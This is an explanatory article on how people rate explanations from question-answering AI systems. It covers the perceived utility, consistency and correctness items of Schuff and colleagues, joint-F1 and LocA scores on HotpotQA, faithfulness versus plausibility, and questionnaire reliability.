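# Rating AI explanations on separate dimensions: utility, consistency and answer correctness

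## What are raters asked about an explanation?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Many systems in this field return both an answer and an explanation, which is material that shows, or purports to show, why the system gave that answer. Researchers evaluate explanations partly by asking people to rate them. Raters typically see a question, the system's answer and the explanation, and then judge whether the explanation helps them decide if the answer is right, whether it helps them understand how the system reached the answer, and whether the answer is right.

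In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) collected these three judgements from crowdworkers, who are paid to do small online tasks. Perceived utility is whether the rater thinks the explanation helps in deciding if the answer is correct. Perceived consistency is whether they think it helps in understanding how the model reached its answer. Perceived correctness is whether they think the answer is correct. The crowdworkers rated question-answering systems older than today's language models, but the judgements do not depend on the type of system.

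Two of these names are easy to misread because other researchers use them differently. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) uses "consistency" to mean agreement between a model's answer and its explanation, but elsewhere the word often means freedom from logical contradiction. Sun uses "utility" to mean how much an explanation actually helps a user towards a goal, such as making more accurate decisions. A researcher can measure that help by observing users' decisions, whereas a rating records only whether a person believes the explanation helped.

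### Forms of explanation and their readers

One form of explanation for text-based systems is the highlight, which marks the input words that mattered most to the output. If a system classifies "I like this movie" as positive, the highlight would probably fall on "like". One way to find such words is to delete or mask each word in turn and measure how much the model's output changes. Another form of explanation is a set of supporting sentences, which the system selects from a text as evidence for its answer. Schuff (2024), in *Human-centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Natural Language Processing*, compares these sentences to the snippets under a search engine's results and classes them as justifications that can also have some value as explanations.

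A model can also write a reason in its own words. Given a picture caption about a man leaning over a pickup truck, a system might answer that the man is touching a truck and explain that leaning over a truck implies touching it. Some systems generate the answer first, some generate the reason first, and others generate both together. The order matters for understanding how the system reached its answer, because a reason written afterwards cannot have contributed to it. Raters usually cannot tell the order from the finished text.

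The last form is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. Sun notes that researchers introduced it mainly to improve performance on multi-step problems. The visible steps may or may not also explain the answer.

An explanation's quality depends as much on who reads it as on its form. Readers are commonly divided into developers, domain experts and lay users. A coloured map of word importance may suit a developer looking for faults in a model but mean little to someone who only uses the product. Schuff and colleagues (2022) point out that a perfect explanation in Spanish is useless to someone who reads only English. They conclude that any evaluation holds for a particular group of readers who can be expected to respond in broadly similar ways.

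*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with industry practitioners and academic researchers, who differed over what an explanation is. Of those interviewed, 73% reported low satisfaction with current explanation methods. Because definitions differ, a rating means little until the researcher specifies who the raters were and what they saw.

### From a construct to a rating

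A construct is the quality that a study sets out to measure. An item is one question or statement in a questionnaire, together with its answer scale. For example, a study can measure the construct of perceived utility with a statement that the explanation was helpful and seven boxes running from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Choosing how to measure a construct is called operationalisation. Schuff gives the example of the hypothesis that a new explanation method makes users better at detecting false predictions. To test it, the researcher must define "better" in measurable terms, for instance that users accept a smaller share of the system's incorrect answers.

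A rating item can fail to measure what it is meant to. If a rater takes "helpful" to mean "pleasant to read", no one can detect the misunderstanding from the score alone. For the same reason, two items with different wording may measure the same thing.

Raters may also judge either one answer with its explanation (a per-instance rating) or the whole system after a period of use (a per-system rating). In the 2022 study, raters judged utility, consistency and correctness for every answer, and at the end they rated the system's usability and the mental effort it required. Per-system questionnaires remain common. In *CoWriter* (2026), a study of people writing together with a language model, participants rated 37 statements after each writing session, including the four items of the UMUX usability scale, which Schuff and colleagues had also used.

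Whether raters judge each explanation or the system as a whole affects what a study can find out. If a system explains eight answers well and two badly, a rating of the whole system can't show whether the bad explanations accompanied wrong answers. Per-instance ratings let researchers check this by matching each rating to its answer.

That matching requires a record of actual correctness, established independently of the rater. In an earlier user study, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, compared each system answer by hand with a reference answer. They allowed harmless differences in wording, so "Firth of Clyde, Scotland" counted as equivalent to "Firth of Clyde". Each participant then judged the answers, and the researchers counted a false positive when a participant accepted a wrong one. They considered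 this error dangerous wherever safety is at stake.

They also calculated overestimation, the share of answers that participants accepted minus the share that were actually correct. It averaged 2.93% for the existing model they used as a baseline. Overestimation can be small even when people judge poorly. If seven of ten answers are correct, and a rater rejects two of the correct ones and accepts two of the three incorrect ones, the rater has misjudged four answers. Overestimation is still zero, because the rater accepted seven.

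### Faithfulness, plausibility and proxy scores

Besides the three ratings, three other terms describe explanations. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's answer. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. A proxy score is an automatic score that researchers use in place of human judgement, such as the overlap between the model's explanation and a reference explanation written or selected by people.

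Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that an explanation can have either faithfulness or plausibility without the other. In their example, a separate text generator learns from human-written explanations and is then attached to a model. It will tend to produce convincing reasons, but these may have nothing to do with the model's decision. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that research on fabricated content often uses "faithfulness" to mean fidelity to the user's input rather than to the model's own reasoning.

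Ratings of perceived consistency don't measure faithfulness, though both concern how the model reached its answer. The rater sees only the question, the answer and the explanation, not the model's computation. Schuff and colleagues (2022) therefore assumed that explanations were faithful and considered only the qualities that a reader can perceive.

### A worked example: the desert around Ghanzi

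The 2022 study drew its questions from HotpotQA (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), a collection of about 113,000 questions based on Wikipedia. Crowdworkers wrote most of the questions to require information from two articles. For example, to answer when the singer of Radiohead was born, a reader must first find out that the singer is Thom Yorke and then look up his date of birth. The crowdworkers also marked the sentences they had relied on, and these became the reference explanations.

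In the version of the task that Schuff and colleagues used, a system receives a question and ten paragraphs, two with the needed information and eight distractors. The system has to return an answer (yes, no or a stretch of text from the paragraphs) and the sentences that support it.

One of the questions asks for the area of the desert that surrounds Ghanzi, a town in western Botswana. Answering it requires one sentence that places Ghanzi in the middle of the Kalahari Desert and another that gives the Kalahari's area as 900,000 square kilometres. A system that Schuff and colleagues (2020) examined returned the correct area, but its explanation left out the only sentence that contains this figure. The explanation did include the sentence that places Ghanzi in the Kalahari, along with an irrelevant one about the size of Ghanzi.

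Such a mismatch can arise from a common design in which one component read the text and two separate outputs used the result, one to predict the answer and the other to select the sentences. Training rewarded each output for matching the human reference but did not force the answer to come from the selected sentences. The Ghanzi output contains one "silent fact", Schuff and colleagues' (2020) term for a sentence that the model uses but leaves out of its explanation, and one "unused fact", their term for a selected sentence with no relation to the answer.

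A careful rater would have trouble with perceived correctness. Raters in the 2022 study were instructed to rely only on the system's explanation, which contains no figure for the Kalahari. A rater who remembers the desert's size can mark the answer as correct, but anyone else has to guess or reject it for lack of evidence. A hurried rater might mistake the size of Ghanzi district, about 118,000 square kilometres, for the relevant evidence and judge the answer badly wrong. These judgments don't affect actual correctness, since the answer is right.

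Perceived utility should be low. Schuff and colleagues (2020) go slightly too far when they call the explanation useless to the user, who cannot check the answer against it. The sentence about the town's location establishes that the desert is the Kalahari, which helps a reader who knows how big the Kalahari is, but it gives other readers no way to check the number.

The same rater has a little more evidence for judging perceived consistency. Half of the reasoning is visible, because the system evidently connected Ghanzi with the Kalahari, and the rater can reasonably suppose that it then found the area elsewhere in the text. A middling score would be reasonable, but so would a low one from a stricter rater who notices that the number appears in neither sentence and that the size of Ghanzi plays no obvious part. A person can form some idea of how the system got its answer and still be unable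 to tell whether the answer is right. One participant in the 2022 study had much the same experience with another output, writing "I see why the model thought it" but adding that the explanation offered no useful information.

Small changes to the output produce other combinations of ratings. Suppose the system had answered with the area of Ghanzi and shown only the sentence stating that area. The rater could see that the answer was wrong because the system had confused the district with the desert, so perceived consistency and utility would both be high and perceived correctness would be low. Now suppose the system had shown both of the right sentences but answered 500,000 square kilometres. Perceived utility would stay high because the rater could still use the explanation to reject the answer, but perceived consistency would drop because the rater could not tell where the figure came from.

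Proxy scores register little of this. The usual one for HotpotQA is F1, which combines precision, the share of selected sentences that are in the reference, with recall, the share of reference sentences that the system selected:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The original Ghanzi output selected two sentences, one of which is among the two in the reference, so the explanation's precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5, even though it lets hardly anyone check the answer. The answer scores 1. The imagined explanation that revealed the system's mistake would have an F1 of 0, because its only sentence is not in the reference.

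A rater's three scores can differ because each concerns something different. Perceived utility depends on whether the explanation gives the rater grounds for accepting or rejecting the answer, and perceived consistency depends on whether the rater can follow how it leads to the answer. Perceived correctness can rest on what the rater knew before seeing the explanation. In the most ordinary case, though, the scores have no reason to differ. If the system had included the sentence about the Kalahari's area, a careful rater would have given high scores on all three items, but so would a careless rater who formed one good impression and scored every item to match it. High scores on all three items therefore don't show whether raters judge utility, consistency and correctness separately in practice, even though the three can differ in principle.

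## Why not give an explanation a single quality score?

Leaderboards, the public tables that rank AI systems, usually rank them by a single number. Schuff and colleagues (2022) argue that this is a mistake for explanations, because explanation quality has several dimensions and an explanation can do well on one and badly on another. Some arguments for this view apply to any single score, while others apply only to the scores researchers have been using.

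### The same explanation with a different system behind it

Suppose system A answers a question and gives an explanation that is both plausible (convincing to readers) and faithful (true to how A works). Someone then keeps the explanation but replaces A with system B, which reaches the same answer by another route. The explanation is as plausible as before because its text hasn't changed, but it may no longer be faithful. With a single quality score, this loss would go unnoticed if the score stayed the same, and readers couldn't tell which quality had changed if it fell.

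Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues had already carried out a version of this swap in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's output. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing the network had learned was left. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps throughout. Some maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in an image without using the model. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird highlighted will probably find the map reasonable whichever network produced it.

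Critics have disputed how much the experiment proves. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some of its conclusions may be artefacts of the chosen tasks. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) points out that if the early layers ignore a feature of the image, that feature is irrelevant both before and after randomising the later layers. A faithful map should leave it unmarked both times, so the maps should be somewhat similar. This objection is weaker once every layer is random. In any case, the swap argument requires only one possible case in which an explanation remains plausible but is no longer faithful.

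A swap may not break the link between explanation and system if the new system reads the explanation before answering, because the text can then influence what it does. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave one language model's written reasoning to others, after removing any explicit statement of the answer. On a set of medical calculations, sharing the reasoning raised the rate at which five models agreed with each other from 25% to 66%, though some of that agreement was on wrong answers. In the swap that Schuff and colleagues imagine, however, system B only displays the explanation.

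The swap argument also has limited bearing on the three ratings, because a rater who can't see inside the system would give the same score for perceived consistency before and after the swap. The argument shows that what readers perceive can differ from what is true of the model, but not that one perceived quality can differ from another.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg describe an invented system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users who trust the nicer-looking highlights will accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones, even though the highlights don't reflect the model's reasoning. A user who noticed the pattern could reasonably rate utility high and consistency low.

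A single score may not be enough even for faithfulness. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), one account might require the model's computation to run through the explanation, while another might require only that removing the explanation lowers the model's score. Sun adds that tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions and can give different results for the same kind of explanation.

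### Good explanations of wrong answers

The HotpotQA leaderboard ranks systems by joint-F1, which merges the quality of the answer with that of the explanation. The calculation starts from the precision and recall of each, counted in words for the answer and in sentences for the explanation:

joint precision = answer precision × explanation precision

joint recall = answer recall × explanation recall

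joint-F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall / (joint precision + joint recall)

The original Ghanzi output, with its correct answer and half-right explanation, has a joint-F1 of 0.5. An output with a complete explanation and an answer whose precision and recall are both 0.5 gets the same score. If either the answer or the explanation has nothing in common with the reference, joint-F1 is 0. The imagined system that gave the area of Ghanzi instead of the Kalahari and showed the sentence that misled it therefore gets 0. A random answer with random sentences also gets 0, though a reader would learn nothing from it about what went wrong.

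Schuff and colleagues (2020) object that an explanation deserves a score above 0 if it lets the user identify the system's failure. The reference explains only the correct answer, so when a system answers wrongly, overlap with the reference measures how well the explanation's sentences support an answer the system did not give.

Schuff and colleagues found silent facts (used but not shown) and unused facts (shown but irrelevant) by reading the outputs of two HotpotQA systems. Some of the unused facts did not even mention the people, places or things named in the question. To measure part of this problem without a reference, they proposed the answer-location score, or LocA:

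LocA = I / (A + O)

A is the total number of answers, I is the number that appear inside the system's explanation, and O is the number that appear in the text but outside the explanation. If a system gives ten answers, eight inside and two outside, LocA is 8 / (10 + 2), or about 0.67. This is lower than the share of answers inside the explanation, 0.8, because each answer outside it is left out of I and also adds to O.

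LocA reverses the order of the two Ghanzi outputs. The correct answer counts as outside its explanation, which lacks the sentence with the Kalahari's area, and the wrong answer counts as inside its explanation. But LocA can't detect unused facts, or silent facts that don't contain the answer, such as a missing sentence about where Ghanzi lies. A system can also get a perfect score by presenting all the text as its explanation. Schuff and colleagues (2022) built an artificial system that gave the correct answers and presented every sentence of all ten paragraphs. Its LocA was 1.00 and its joint-F1 was 0.12.

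A wrong answer with a good explanation is thus a strong objection to joint-F1 but a weaker one to single scores in general, since LocA is also a single score and handles this case better. The case does show that a correct answer and a useful explanation are separate. Users most need a revealing explanation when the answer is wrong, and that is when multiplying the answer and explanation scores erases the explanation's value.

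### Readers and their purposes

An explanation's quality depends on its reader, so a score from one group may mislead another. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workplace AI, the same explanation could slow experts down and give trainees too little guidance, so one participant sketched two separate designs. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes skin-diagnosis experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations made lay participants more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced physicians were better at resisting its wrong advice.

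However, an explanation's purpose may matter more than which group its users belong to. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) asked 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 crowdworkers with investment experience how important twelve qualities of an explanation were for various tasks. On a five-point scale, the combined average for faithfulness was 4.66 for auditing a model and 4.10 for assessing what a system can do. Ease of understanding was rated lower for auditing (3.60) than for assessing capabilities (4.24). The two groups differed on some qualities overall, but the researchers found no significant difference in how their priorities shifted from task to task. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference.

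User-dependence alone would justify only one overall score for each group of users. The reason to score qualities separately is that their weights depend on the task. Suppose one explanation method scores 5 for faithfulness and 2 for ease of understanding, and another scores 2 and 5. Weighted by the averages above, the faithful method scores higher for auditing, by 30.5 to 27.3, while the easy one scores higher for assessing capabilities, by 29.4 to 29.0. Nobody could make this calculation from one overall score, because the weights apply to the individual qualities.

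Ratings of some qualities also depend on the reader far more than ratings of others. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had the language model GPT-5.4 rate explanations on eight qualities while playing a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. The role accounted for roughly 71% of the variation in ratings of simplicity but only 7% for faithfulness. The model's ratings agreed fairly well with those of 48 people (a rank correlation of 0.69), but the model was still only simulating the four kinds of reader.

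### Improvements that cancel out

When a single score rises, a developer can't tell whether every quality improved or whether one improved at the expense of another. Schuff and colleagues (2020) provide a real example, though they did not present it as one. They modified an existing HotpotQA system in two ways. The first change forced the system to choose its sentences and then discard all the others before answering. The second added a penalty during training for mismatches between answer and explanation. The results, in percent, were:

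| System | Answer F1 | Explanation F1 | Joint-F1 | LocA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 63.8 | 79.3 | 52.5 | 60.5 |
| With discarding | 60.0 | 80.1 | 50.7 | 70.6 |
| With training penalty | 63.6 | 75.6 | 49.7 | 67.9 |
| With both | 60.6 | 77.5 | 49.0 | 75.6 |

Joint-F1 ranks the existing system first and the system with both changes last, while LocA ranks them the other way round. A developer who used only joint-F1 would have rejected both changes, though each helped participants in a user study judge the answers. Even the explanation's own F1 does not show what the training penalty changed. It fell by less than four points, while recall rose from 85.3% to 93.3% and precision fell from 78.0% to 66.8%. The system left out fewer relevant sentences but included more irrelevant ones, which could suit a careful checker but not someone in a hurry.

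Single ratings by people can be just as uninformative. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, gave participants practice in choosing when to claim US Social Security benefits. Some received explanations with real information, and others received empty ones that only looked like explanations. Participants rated both kinds as equally satisfying, but those given real information did better in a later test.

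Ratings by language-model judges show similar differences among qualities. In *From XAI to Stories* (2026), a study of written explanations of forecasts, "helpfulness", meaning whether readers could judge the forecast's accuracy, depended heavily on which language model wrote the explanation. Relevance to lay readers also depended on the quality of the forecasting model and the wording of the instructions. A developer could not tell from an average of such qualities which part of the system to work on.

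### The case for one score

People choosing between systems need to rank them, and several separate scores may not produce a clear order. In *XAI-Arena*, no explanation method was best on all eight qualities. The method rated highest for faithfulness was not rated highest for clarity or for helping users decide what to do. Schuff and colleagues (2022) concede that multiple scores can make it hard to name a winner, and they suggest sorting systems into ranked tiers (Pareto fronts) without averaging their scores.

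The choice of score can change how systems rank even when it doesn't change which one comes first. Schuff and colleagues ranked nine real HotpotQA systems by five different criteria, and FE2H on ALBERT came first every time. Lower down, the choice of criterion mattered a great deal. A system called S2G-large was fourth by joint-F1, third by users' ratings of usability and last by LocA.

Separate ratings also take more of raters' time and attention. To avoid tiring them, Schuff and colleagues gave each crowdworker only 25 questions from a pool of 100, but three ratings per question still meant 75 judgements per person. With a single rating, the same number of judgements could cover three times as many questions, which would give a more dependable average. If the three ratings turned out to carry nearly the same information, the extra two would not be worth the effort.

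These are good reasons to want a single score at the end of an evaluation, but only the extra work for raters is a reason to collect just one from the start. Researchers who collect separate scores can still combine them later, using weights suited to a particular use, as Liao and colleagues propose. They can't recover the separate scores if they asked raters only about overall quality.

### Different meanings and different ratings

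People debating whether to split the score often conflate two claims. One is that utility, consistency and correctness are conceptually separable, meaning that they are different concepts. The other is that they are empirically separable, meaning that people's ratings of them differ enough to distinguish them statistically. The first claim can be true without the second. For example, the lengths of a person's left and right legs are different quantities, and a surgeon may need to know both. But in a survey of healthy adults, the two would correlate almost perfectly, so measuring the second leg would add very little.

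The arguments for separate ratings show only that the qualities differ in meaning. One case, even an imaginary one, in which an explanation has one quality but lacks another is enough to show that. The punctuation example shows that an explanation can help a user judge answers without showing how the model works, and the Ghanzi example shows that a useful explanation can accompany a wrong answer. Neither shows how common such cases are. If good explanations nearly always come with right answers, even careful raters' scores will rise and fall together, as careless raters' scores do. Two questions about the same quality can also receive different scores because of their wording or their place in the questionnaire.

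Schuff and colleagues (2022) call dimensions that can vary independently "orthogonal", which is confusing because orthogonal measures in statistics are uncorrelated. The swap argument does not show that faithfulness and plausibility are uncorrelated in real systems. Liao and colleagues are more careful about their twelve qualities, noting that some, such as compactness and ease of understanding, probably rise together, while others move in opposite directions. *XAI-Arena* defines clarity, simplicity and interpretability separately and asks a different question about each, yet the ratings of all three correlated strongly. A language model gave those ratings, so they do not show whether people would distinguish the three any better.

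## How are the three constructs turned into questionnaire items?

Schuff and colleagues (2022) measured each construct with one statement:

- Perceived correctness: "The answer is correct." Raters chose between "incorrect" and "correct".
- Perceived utility: "The explanation helps me to decide if the answer is correct." The scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).
- Perceived consistency: "The explanation helps me to understand how the model came up with its answer." The scale was the same.

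All three statements appeared in this order on one screen, below the question, the system's answer and the explanation. Raters were told to use only the system's explanation and that they did not have to look for the answer online.

On one of these screens, the question was "Like cereal, Horilka is made from?" and the system answered "distilled from grain". Its explanation had one sentence about the usual ingredients of horilka, a Ukrainian spirit, and another defining a cereal as a grass grown for its grain. Most readers could follow this, but the answer doesn't quite fit the question, where "grain" alone would be correct. With only two options, a rater has to mark such an answer fully right or fully wrong.

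### Where the wording came from

Two of the items are adapted from a user study that Schuff and colleagues (2020) ran with an earlier set of systems. Participants answered yes or no to "Do you think the system's answer is correct?" and rated the statement "The given explanation helps me to decide if the answer is correct" on a five-point scale. For the 2022 study, the researchers turned the correctness question into a statement. They dropped the word "given" from the other item, lengthened its scale from five points to seven, and renamed what it measured from helpfulness to utility.

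The 2020 questionnaire had no item about how the model reached its answer, so none of its items closely matches the consistency item. The 2022 paper nevertheless describes the consistency item as similar to ones in the 2020 study and in work by Nourani and colleagues (2019) on how meaningful and meaningless explanations affect trust. That attribution fits the utility item better, since the 2020 study took its helpfulness measure from Nourani and colleagues.

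For the correctness item, Schuff and colleagues also cite Bussone and colleagues (2015), who studied systems that support clinical decisions, and e-SNLI (2018), a dataset of written explanations for whether one sentence follows from another. The 2020 study used a measure from Bussone and colleagues called agreement, the share of a system's outputs that users accept as correct. A rater's answers to the 2022 item give the same measure. e-SNLI is less closely related to the item, because the human ratings that Schuff and colleagues discuss from it concern the quality of explanations.

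Two of the 2020 items have no counterpart in 2022. One asked participants whether they had already known the answer, and the researchers excluded the responses of those who had. In 2022 they instead relied on telling raters to use only the explanation, which is hard to do if they already know the answer. This instruction also makes the correctness rating partly a judgement of the explanation, as the Ghanzi example showed.

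The other item was "I am confident that my choice is correct", rated on a five-point scale. Together with the yes-or-no question, it could separate a firm yes from a guess. One participant in the 2022 study showed why this matters, writing "My default answer is incorrect, until the system proves it to be true." Here, "incorrect" could mean either that the answer was wrong or that the explanation had not shown whether it was right. Schuff and colleagues concluded that different wording might better capture the range of perceived correctness.

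### Goodness and satisfaction

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) divides explanation quality differently, separating an explanation's goodness from users' satisfaction with it. Researchers who did not build the system use a checklist to judge the explanation's goodness independently of its use, while users rate their satisfaction on a scale after working with the system. The two instruments have similar content and differ mainly in who gives the judgement and when. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) describes the satisfaction scale as the user-centred variant of the checklist.

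The satisfaction scale has eight statements, each with five levels of agreement. Five cover whether the user understands how the tool works, whether the explanation is satisfying, detailed enough and complete, and whether it tells the user how to use the tool. The other three cover whether the explanation is useful to the user's goals, shows how accurate the tool is and lets the user judge when to trust it. The statement about trust is closest to perceived utility, and the one about understanding is closest to perceived consistency, but both concern the tool as a whole rather than a single answer.

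To choose the statements for their scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 practitioners which of nine drafts were essential for measuring satisfaction. The practitioners were at a meeting of researchers funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Many found the statement about irrelevant details confusing, and the team left it out of the final scale. It was the only statement where agreeing meant rating the explanation lower.

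There is little evidence that the scale works. Eight volunteers rated good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The volunteers also can't have used the final version, because its eight five-point statements add up to at most 40.

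The table compares these instruments with the 2020 and 2022 items and with two items from ACORN, a dataset of rated explanations.

| Instrument | Construct | Wording | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuff and colleagues (2022) | Correctness | "The answer is correct" | One answer |
| Schuff and colleagues (2022) | Utility | "The explanation helps me to decide if the answer is correct" | One answer |
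| Schuff and colleagues (2022) | Consistency | "The explanation helps me to understand how the model came up with its answer" | One answer |
| Schuff and colleagues (2020) | Helpfulness | "The given explanation helps me to decide if the answer is correct" | One answer |
| Hoffman checklist | Goodness | Much the same content as the satisfaction scale | Explanation, judged by outside researchers |
| Hoffman scale | Satisfaction | Eight statements, such as "From the explanation, I understand how the [software, algorithm, tool] works" | Whole system, after use |
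| ACORN | Supports | "Which answer does it justify?" | One explanation |
| ACORN | Overall | "How good is the given explanation, overall?" | One explanation |

### Rating an explanation aspect by aspect

*ACORN* (Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings of 3,500 written explanations for multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, some written by people and others by language models. Five crowdworkers rated each explanation on eight aspects, for a total of 140,000 ratings. The researchers selected their 28 raters from about 700 applicants through a test and trial rounds, and gave them detailed guidelines with examples.

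To test whether a language model could replace a human rater, the researchers substituted a model for one randomly chosen person and recalculated how well the five sets of ratings agreed. The table compares agreement among five people with agreement among four people plus GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

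| Aspect | What the rater judged | Possible ratings | Five people | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | Which answer the explanation justifies | An answer or none | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Overall | How good it is | 1 to 5 stars | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Well-written | Whether it is coherent and fluent | Yes, no | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Related | Whether it is relevant | Yes, no | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Factual | Whether its facts are true | Yes, no, not applicable | 0.40 | 0.44 |
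| New information | How much it adds in support of the answer | Four levels | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Unnecessary information | Whether it has needless statements | Yes, no | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Contrastive | Whether it shows how the answers differ | Yes, no | 0.78 | 0.79 |

People agreed most about which answer an explanation justified and whether it contrasted the answers, both of which a reader can check against the text. They agreed least about whether the explanation was well written, even with the guidelines. The 2022 utility and consistency items are even harder to check against the text because they concern an effect on the rater.

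GPT-4o slightly raised agreement on six aspects and slightly lowered it on two. Higher agreement shows that the model's ratings resembled the people's, but not that it could replace them. Brassard and colleagues found that the rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and the majority view of the five people was 0.90 for contrast but only 0.46 for unnecessary information. Ratings from two people and a model had a correlation of at best 0.83 with the five-person majority, compared with 0.89 for three people. They therefore advised against replacing human raters completely.

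These results depend heavily on the model. An earlier version of the paper, *Acorn* (2024), tested older models and found that replacing a person lowered agreement more often than not. Today's models are much more capable than those tested in either version, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

The "supports" aspect offers another way to study how the answer and explanation relate. The rater says which answer the explanation justifies, and the researcher compares that answer with the one the model gave, without having to guess how the model worked. Brassard and colleagues treat a mismatch as a sign that the explanation is unfaithful. A match is much weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful, because a reason made up after the answer will usually support that answer too.

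Their raters had instructions to judge overall quality independently of the other aspects. When the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the overall rating from the other ratings, the amount of new information accounted for 58% of the model's predictive importance, factual accuracy for 20% and good writing for only 7%. "Overall quality" in this dataset therefore means something close to informativeness, which no one could have known from the item's wording. Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2022), whose earlier dataset *COPA-SSE* has only a single star rating per explanation, had already warned against using the stars to measure any one quality, such as relevance or thoroughness.

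### What raters have to know to answer

The words "helps me" in the utility and consistency items require raters to report how the explanation affected them. To answer accurately, raters would have to compare what they think after reading the explanation with what they would have thought without it, which they can only imagine because they never see the answer alone. A low utility rating could mean that the explanation was poor or that the rater didn't need it. Shymanski and colleagues cite researchers who reject subjective measures for human-AI teams and recommend measuring the team's performance instead.

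The utility item also mentions correctness, which links it to the correctness item above it on the screen. Raters reach it after marking the answer as correct or incorrect, and someone who has just chosen "correct" may call the explanation helpful to justify that choice. Putting the utility item first might only reverse the influence, but varying the order among raters would let researchers measure it.

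"Decide if the answer is correct" is also ambiguous. Schuff and colleagues mean "decide whether", so an explanation that exposes a wrong answer should get a high rating. A hurried rater may read it as "see that the answer is correct" and give the same explanation a low rating because the answer is wrong. The utility rating would then reflect perceived correctness, even though the rater had found the explanation useful. "Helps me to tell whether the answer is right or wrong" would be harder to misread this way.

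To answer the consistency item, raters would need to know how the model worked, which nobody can tell from the screen alone. Hoffman and colleagues more carefully define satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand the system. In a presentation, Hoffman (2019) listed fidelity, or truth to the system, among the criteria for a good explanation but not among the judgements to collect from users. The wording "The explanation gives me an idea of how the system may have reached its answer" would be closer to what raters can know. It would also avoid the word "model", which may confuse crowdworkers because the rest of the screen refers to a "system".

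Both explanation items are favourable statements on the same scale, so a rater who tends to agree with everything will give high scores for both utility and consistency. The UMUX usability questionnaire at the end of the same study guards against this tendency by mixing two favourable statements, such as "This system is easy to use", with two unfavourable ones, such as "Using this system is a frustrating experience". Someone who strongly agrees with all four gets a middling score. However, some readers find unfavourable statements confusing, as Hoffman and colleagues found with the one about irrelevant details.

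### One item per construct

Any rating contains some error, because people misread statements, lose concentration or click the wrong box. The reliability of a rating is the share of the variation in scores that is not due to such error. If a questionnaire has several items for one construct, researchers can estimate reliability from how closely the answers to those items agree. A common estimate is Cronbach's alpha, which for *k* items with an average correlation of *r* is approximately:

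alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Hoffman and colleagues report an alpha of 0.86 for their eight-item satisfaction scale, which corresponds to an average correlation between items of about 0.43. But they report an average correlation of 0.71, which would give an alpha of about 0.95, so the two figures are inconsistent. Either figure still gives some evidence of how reliable the total score is. With one item per construct, alpha can't be calculated because there are no correlations between items.

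The missing estimate matters most when researchers want to know whether two ratings measure different things. If the errors in the two ratings are unrelated, they weaken the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first item × reliability of second item)

A correlation of 0.5 between utility and consistency ratings can mean different things depending on how reliable the items are. If both items are free of error, the true correlation is also 0.5, and the two constructs are clearly different. If both have a reliability of 0.5, the true correlation is 1, and the items measure the same thing with a lot of noise. The errors may also be related. For example, a rater in a good mood might score both items too high, which would make the constructs look more alike than they are.

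There is still a reasonable case for using one item per construct. Each system in the 2022 study received 125 ratings per statement, from five people. Averaging that many ratings largely cancels out accidental errors, though not a misreading shared by many raters. Using three items per construct would also have increased each person's judgements from 75 to 225.

A cheaper check is to repeat an item. To screen out careless raters in *COPA-SSE*, Brassard and colleagues had each crowdworker rate five explanations and then rate the first one again, and they disregarded the ratings of anyone whose two scores differed by more than one star. The same data can also show how much an item's scores vary by chance, although they will somewhat understate this variation if people remember their first rating.

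More items help only if they measure the same construct. The Hoffman scale combines statements about understanding, usefulness, accuracy and trust into one score. A high alpha means that people who rated one statement highly tended to rate the others highly too, which makes the total a reliable measure of satisfaction. But the total doesn't separately measure whether an explanation helps someone check an answer or understand how the system works.

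### One label, several meanings

Other researchers besides Sun also give these names different meanings, and "consistency" is the most confusing. Schuff and colleagues use it for one of the three ratings, but they also call the automatic score LocA a measure of "answer-explanation consistency". Brassard and colleagues, like Sun, use the word for a match between the model's answer and its explanation. In a trust questionnaire that Hoffman and colleagues reviewed, it means stability over time, since the statement that the system "analyzes problems consistently" appears alongside one about responding the same way under the same conditions.

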